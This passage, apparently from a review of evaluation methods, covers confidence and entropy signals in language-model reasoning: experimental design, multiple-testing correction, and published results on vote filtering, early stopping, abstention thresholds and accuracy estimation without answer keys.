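1. **Write down the decisions first.** Record how to compute the score, whether high or low values should mean "right", the prompt, the temperature, the token limit and the extraction program. Set the threshold on development data and then leave it alone. An evaluator who chooses the direction after seeing the results can turn an AUROC of 0.39 into 0.61, and even pure noise will then always seem better than chance. Althoubi recorded 16 predictions before the relevant analyses, of which 11 held, four failed and one held in part.

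2. **Count the expected errors.** Use the accuracy from a small pilot to estimate how many right and wrong answers each benchmark will provide. With 100 of each from different problems, the margin at an AUROC of 0.70 is ±0.07. If two signals are likely to differ by 0.03, a 30-problem competition can't settle which is better.

3. **Hold out whole benchmarks.** Splitting one benchmark at random leaves the same format and subject on both sides. Fit any weights and thresholds on some benchmarks and test them on others, including at least one with a different answer format. If the signal has to work on future models, hold out a model family too.

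4. **Run several seeds.** Use at least ten for benchmarks with a few dozen problems and about three for larger ones. Keep the results of each run separate so that the spread remains visible. If new problems are available, compare the costs before adding more runs. On their programming benchmark, Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculate that repetition starts to pay when a new verified problem costs more than about 3.5 generated answers, and that five runs are best when it costs about 88. Two or three runs were enough to estimate how much further repetition would help.

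5. **Change the other settings one at a time.** Vary the prompt, the temperature and the extraction program on at least one benchmark with plenty of errors. Extraction is the cheapest to test because the traces can stay the same. Include the length baseline in every comparison and check the grader each time the answer format changes.

6. **Redraw whole problems.** Compute intervals with a cluster bootstrap, keeping all the seeds and samples of a problem together. For a comparison between signals, report the interval for the difference.

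7. **Correct for multiple tests.** Testing 20 useless signals at the usual 5% level produces one false success on average. The Holm–Bonferroni method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that fails.

8. **Report the worst case and the changes in rank.** Give the lowest AUROC and the highest ECE over the held-out benchmarks, along with their intervals, because the lowest of many noisy figures tends to be lower than its true value. Also report how often each signal came first and last.

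The correction in step 7 can remove every apparent success. Althoubi compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with a plain majority vote, on eight models and five benchmarks, in 280 tests. Five had a p-value below 0.05, and the smallest was 0.016. Reporting only those five would have made weighting appear to work. But Holm–Bonferroni requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/280, or about 0.00018, so none of the results was significant. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, which limited the tests' power but also means that weighting had little practical effect.

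### A worked table

Suppose an evaluator follows this design with two signals, three seeds and four held-out benchmarks. The AUROCs below are invented.

| Benchmark | Signal | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | A | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| School mathematics | B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Science questions | A | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
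| Science questions | B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Competition problems | A | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Competition problems | B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Programming | A | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Programming | B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

With only the first seed and the first three benchmarks, the evaluator would choose signal A, which averages 0.76 compared with 0.71 for B. Over the whole table, the two signals average almost the same, 0.70 for A and 0.71 for B. The choice then depends on the worst case. Signal A drops to 0.55, close to chance, on programming, while B never averages less than 0.67.

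Signal A's averages on different benchmarks differ by as much as 0.24. Testing only across seeds would not have revealed this, since its results on programming are consistently poor and differ by only 0.04 between seeds.

On the competition problems, A leads B with two seeds and trails with the third. If each run gives 15 right and 15 wrong answers, the margin of error for A's average of 0.77 is about ±0.17 for a single run. More seeds would reduce the part of that margin that comes from sampling, but the evaluator needs more competition problems to find out whether A's lead of 0.04 is real. The programming result is more urgent. If the system will answer programming questions, the evaluator should test A on a second programming benchmark before using it for them, and prefer B until then.

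## Deciding what the signal may be used for

A signal that passes these tests still has to improve a decision. Every use has a simple alternative that needs no confidence score, such as taking a plain majority vote or drawing fewer samples, and the signal is worth having only if it works better than that alternative.

### Choosing among samples

DeepConf has the largest reported gains. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per question, drew 512 of them at a time and averaged the results over 64 draws. The table compares a plain majority vote with a weighted vote among the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence. All the benchmarks except GPQA-Diamond are mathematics competitions with about 30 problems each.

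| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 → 93.3 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 93.2 → 93.3 | 69.6 → 83.9 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 → 86.7 | 82.6 → 75.7 | 80.9 → 81.4 | 60.0 → 63.8 | 63.8 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3 → 89.4 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 93.3 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 72.2 → 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.7 → 96.7 | 95.3 → 95.9 | 87.3 → 84.6 | 89.9 → 88.2 | – |
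| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7 → 97.4 | 97.0 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 89.4 | 92.9 → 88.9 | – |

Across all 23 combinations, the filter raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.5%. Most of that gain comes from DeepSeek-8B, and without it the average gain is 0.4 points. The filter lowered accuracy in six combinations, by up to 6.9 points, which Fu and colleagues attribute to questions on which a model is confidently wrong. Keeping nine tenths of the traces eliminates most of these losses but also most of the gains (83.3% on average). All 64 draws use the same problems, and one competition problem is worth about 3.3 points.

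Althoubi ran 280 tests of confidence-weighted voting and found no significant gain in any of them after correction, which seems to contradict this. Six of the seven voting rules used one signal each, and the seventh used the six-signal combination described earlier. With eight samples per problem, the weighted and plain votes differed in only 1,010 of 65,576 cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those. If the plain vote was right in all the others, the net gain in accuracy is 0.2 percentage points.

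The two studies agree, however, on weighting votes by confidence, which is different from filtering out less confident traces. Without a filter, Fu and colleagues' weighted votes averaged 83.0% to 83.2% accuracy, hardly better than the plain vote. Suppose 60 of 100 traces give the same wrong answer with an average confidence of 15, and 40 give the right one with an average of 17. The wrong answer still wins the weighted vote, 900 to 680. But if seven of the ten most confident traces are right, a vote among only those ten gives the right answer. Althoubi notes that the study did not test filtering.

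The number of samples matters too. A tenth of 512 traces leaves 51 votes, but a tenth of eight is less than one trace, so the filter would pick only the most confident trace. The two studies' models and problems overlap only in part. Both include Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, where filtering gained 1.9 and 0.3 points, so the studies' results are not far apart there.

Anyone considering a filter should compare it with a plain vote over the same traces and with a vote among the shortest tenth of them. In Mallappa's audit, trace length predicted correctness at least as well as DeepConf's score, but Fu and colleagues did not include length in their comparison of scores.

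### Saving computation

DeepConf can also save tokens by stopping low-confidence traces while the model is writing them. It stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. The stricter version, which sets its threshold to keep the top tenth of traces, used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a 512-trace majority vote on the four competitions. Its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 7.8 points higher.

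Much of the reduction in tokens comes from stopping when answers agree, not from using token confidence. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping traces with low token confidence reduced the total from 200 million tokens to 140 million, and stopping when answers agreed reduced it further to 66 million. In the milder version, which keeps nine tenths of the traces, the first step saved 6 million tokens and the second saved another 106 million.

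Sharma and Chopra (*Think Just Enough*, 2025) used mean token entropy to decide whether a model should keep working on a question. The model could refine its answer over four steps of up to 8,192 tokens each, but the system stopped it after the first step if mean entropy was no higher than the average for right answers. They report that this saved 27% to 51% of computation with no loss of accuracy, in tests of two GPT-OSS models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond.

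The token savings look overstated. Every AIME figure is a multiple of one thirtieth, so they are probably the share of questions on which the model stopped early. If the model stops after the first of four equally long steps on 11 of 30 questions, it saves about 28% of the tokens, not 37%.

The unchanged accuracy is also weak evidence because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS-120B got 86% of them right after one step and 93% after four, so stopping 11 at random after the first step would lose less than one right answer on average. GPQA-Diamond is a better test. Qwen3 improved from 57% to 71% on it and stopped early on half of the 198 questions. Random stopping would have lost about 14 right answers. However, Sharma and Chopra describe checking the stopped questions against the answers from the full four-step run, which would hide any error that a later step corrected. They also report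 different figures for the same rule in their comparison of threshold rules, with a saving of 24% instead of 43% for Qwen3 on AIME 2024 and a two-point loss of accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B.

The entropy threshold doesn't carry over between settings. The mean entropy of right answers ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 bits across the nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA-Diamond, right and wrong answers had almost the same mean entropy (0.242 and 0.255 bits), so entropy would have helped little in deciding when to stop.

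Mallappa simulated early stopping and compared it with sampling fewer traces. Four of each problem's 16 traces ran to the end to set a baseline, and a detector monitored the confidence of the other 12. The tokens a stopped trace had already used counted toward the total, but its answer was left out of the vote. On MATH-500, with half the tokens needed to run all 16 traces in full, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best detector gave 88.4%. With 70% of the tokens, the figures were 90.8% and 89.4%. On GSM8K, all these methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

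The 1.6-point lead at half the tokens is about three problems in 200, and the study used one small model. It shows that a saving in tokens means little without this comparison, but not that early stopping is harmful. The equivalent comparison for Sharma and Chopra's method would give every question two steps instead of four.

### Withholding or escalating doubtful answers

A system that withholds doubtful answers has to balance coverage, the share of answers it accepts, against risk, the error rate among those it accepts. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold on the signal. The curve starts low and rises to the model's overall error rate at full coverage if the signal is good, and is roughly flat if the signal is useless.

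The table gives an invented example with 1,000 answers on a familiar benchmark and 1,000 on a harder one.

| Accept confidence of at least | Familiar: accepted | Familiar: wrong | Familiar: risk | Harder: accepted | Harder: wrong | Harder: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 250 | 35 | 14.0% |
| 0.8 | 650 | 37 | 5.7% | 500 | 100 | 20.0% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 67 | 8.4% | 700 | 180 | 25.7% |
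| 0 (all answers) | 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% | 1,000 | 360 | 36.0% |

An operator who can tolerate 6% errors would set the threshold at 0.8 and have people check the 350 answers that fall below it. On the harder benchmark, the same threshold lets through 20% errors, and even 0.9 is too low to keep errors to 6%. Without an answer key, the operator's only warning would be that coverage falls from 65% to 50%.

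Shen tested this by choosing thresholds on ARC for a 20% error limit and applying them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's threshold accepted 96% of its answers, and about half of those were wrong. Temperature scaling, fitted separately on each benchmark, reduced Gemma 3 12B's error rate from 32.6% to 20.9% but also reduced its coverage from 99% to 35%. It didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, because that model's confidence scores ranked its answers poorly and rescaling can't correct that.

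Even on a single benchmark, a threshold chosen using a few graded answers may look safer than it is. Shen's guarantee uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the true error rate at which a sample would contain so few errors only 5% of the time. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the limit is 10.2%. This limit is valid for one threshold fixed in advance. An evaluator who picks the best of 20 thresholds has to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the limit to about 14%.

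This is why only three of Shen's 22 combinations qualified at a 20% limit, and none did at 10%. With 200 marked questions and 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answered every question would qualify at 10% only if it made eight errors or fewer. The guarantee also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the marked ones.

Rounded confidence values make the choice of threshold even cruder. For Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, Platt scaling converted a stated confidence of 100 to 94% and a stated confidence of 90 to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%. The system therefore withheld every answer with a stated confidence of 90 or less.

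A system can also send questions with doubtful answers to a stronger model. The baselines for this are sending the same number of questions at random and using one model for every question. Althoubi cites a test by Ding in which routing questions among three models by confidence scored 0.36, while always using the middle model scored 0.40.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Entropy Sentinel, the method of Memoli Buffa and Del Corro for estimating a model's accuracy on a batch of questions, has four steps:

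1. Compute the entropy of every token in a response from its 20 most likely candidates.
2. Reduce these values to eleven statistics: the maximum, mean, standard deviation, five percentiles, two measures of the distribution's shape, and the sum.
3. Train a classifier on graded responses to turn the eleven statistics into a probability that the response is right.
4. Average these probabilities over the batch. Three responses with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give an estimated accuracy of 60%.

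In the main test, the classifier was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on GSM8K and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench. On the other eight benchmarks, the average error was 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini and 15 for GPT-OSS-20B, with a median of 8 across the nine models.

The error depended heavily on the training data. Training on two benchmarks of middling difficulty, MATH and SciBench, gave errors of 6 to 17 points. Training on a single benchmark gave a median error of 20 to 27 points, depending on the model. The classifier needs examples of both high-entropy failures, which are rare in easy benchmarks, and low-entropy successes, which are rare in hard ones.

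If a model is right half the time, grading 25 randomly chosen answers gives an estimate of its accuracy that is off by about 8 points on average, the same as Entropy Sentinel's median error. Entropy Sentinel is therefore most attractive when there are many batches to monitor or when grading is expensive. More traffic won't reduce its error much, because random error on 1,000 responses is only about 1.6 points and the rest is bias. A team could use the estimates to decide which topics to check first, but could easily miss a 5-point drop in accuracy.

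If a team only needs to rank topics from worst to best, the classifier may be unnecessary. The average sum of token entropies, which requires no training, had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.89 to 0.98, compared with 0.76 to 1.00 for the trained estimates. That sum grows with response length, so average length might also rank the benchmarks well, but Memoli Buffa and Del Corro don't report whether it does. They also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and responses cut off at the limit may have provided some of the signal.

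### Judging reasoning on the most confident traces

A model can reach a right answer through poor reasoning, so accuracy doesn't measure how well it reasons. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore rate the reasoning itself, but only in a model's most confident traces, because a system that selects by confidence would use those.

They sampled 16 traces per problem from nine models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. A trace's confidence was the average probability of the least likely tenth of its tokens. For each model and benchmark, they pooled the traces from all problems, kept the most confident 10%, and had GPT-4o-mini rate 50 of those from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The score is the average rating, rescaled linearly so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100. For example, ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give a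 score of 75.

The table shows five of the models. The last column compares the most confident trace for each problem with another randomly chosen trace for that problem.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning score, random traces | Reasoning score, top 10% | Accuracy, top 10% | Gain within a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (7B) | 68.2% | 77.1 | 88.5 | 77.1% | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled (1.5B) | 42.9% | 63.1 | 79.9 | 70.2% | +7.6 |
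| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9% | 77.4 | 69.7 | 79.3% | −13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 73.2 | 68.1 | 64.5% | −9.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.8% | 41.7 | 26.3 | 15.1% | −12.3 |

Selecting traces by confidence changes how the models rank. Qwen2.5-7B ranks first of nine by accuracy but seventh after filtering, while the small DeepSeek model rises from eighth to second. But the filtered score depends both on how well a model reasons and on how well its token probabilities distinguish its good traces, so a low score could reflect a weakness in either.

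The filter also leads to models being compared on different problems. About 64% of problems contribute a trace to the top 10%, and the hardest level of MATH-500 makes up 27% of the benchmark but 21% of the selected traces. Filtering raises the small DeepSeek model's score by 16.8 points, but its most confident trace for a given problem beats a random one by only 7.6 points. Much of the rise may therefore come from which problems the filter selects.

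Repetition also inflates Phi-4-Reasoning's confidence, because repeated text is highly predictable. Many of its most confident traces give a short, correct solution and then repeat "I'll produce answer" for thousands of characters, and GPT-4o-mini marks them down for the repetition. An evaluator should remove such loops before computing confidence.

The ranking also depends on the cut-off. If the filter keeps half of the traces instead of a tenth, Phi-4-Reasoning moves from sixth to second and the small DeepSeek model moves from second to sixth.

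Pathak and colleagues argue that the filtered score predicts whether selecting traces by confidence improves the reasoning. The correlation was 0.49 over 54 combinations of model and benchmark, or 0.37 when a different model rated the outcome. The two would correlate to some extent anyway, because both rise with the quality of the confident traces. An evaluator can measure the gain within a problem directly, and should report scores for random and confident traces side by side.

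### Metrics, baselines and evidence for each use

| Use | Metric | Baseline to beat | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among samples | Accuracy of the final answer; within-problem AUROC | Plain majority vote; vote among the shortest traces | Weighting adds almost nothing (Althoubi). Filtering 512 traces gains 1.5 points on average, mostly from one model, with some losses (Fu and colleagues) |
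| Saving computation | Accuracy at equal token cost | Fewer traces or steps; stopping when answers agree | Large savings reported (Sharma and Chopra), but no advantage over fewer traces in a small model (Mallappa) |
| Withholding or escalating answers | Risk at a given coverage, with an upper limit | Random selection; one model for everything | Works for a few models on the benchmark used to set the threshold; thresholds fail on a harder one (Shen) |
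| Estimating accuracy without a key | Gap between estimated and true accuracy | A small graded sample; average response length | Errors of 3 to 15 points on mathematics and science (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro) |
| Judging reasoning quality | Gain of the most confident trace over a random one for the same problem | Score on random traces | Positive for some models and negative for others; rankings change with the cut-off (Pathak and colleagues) |
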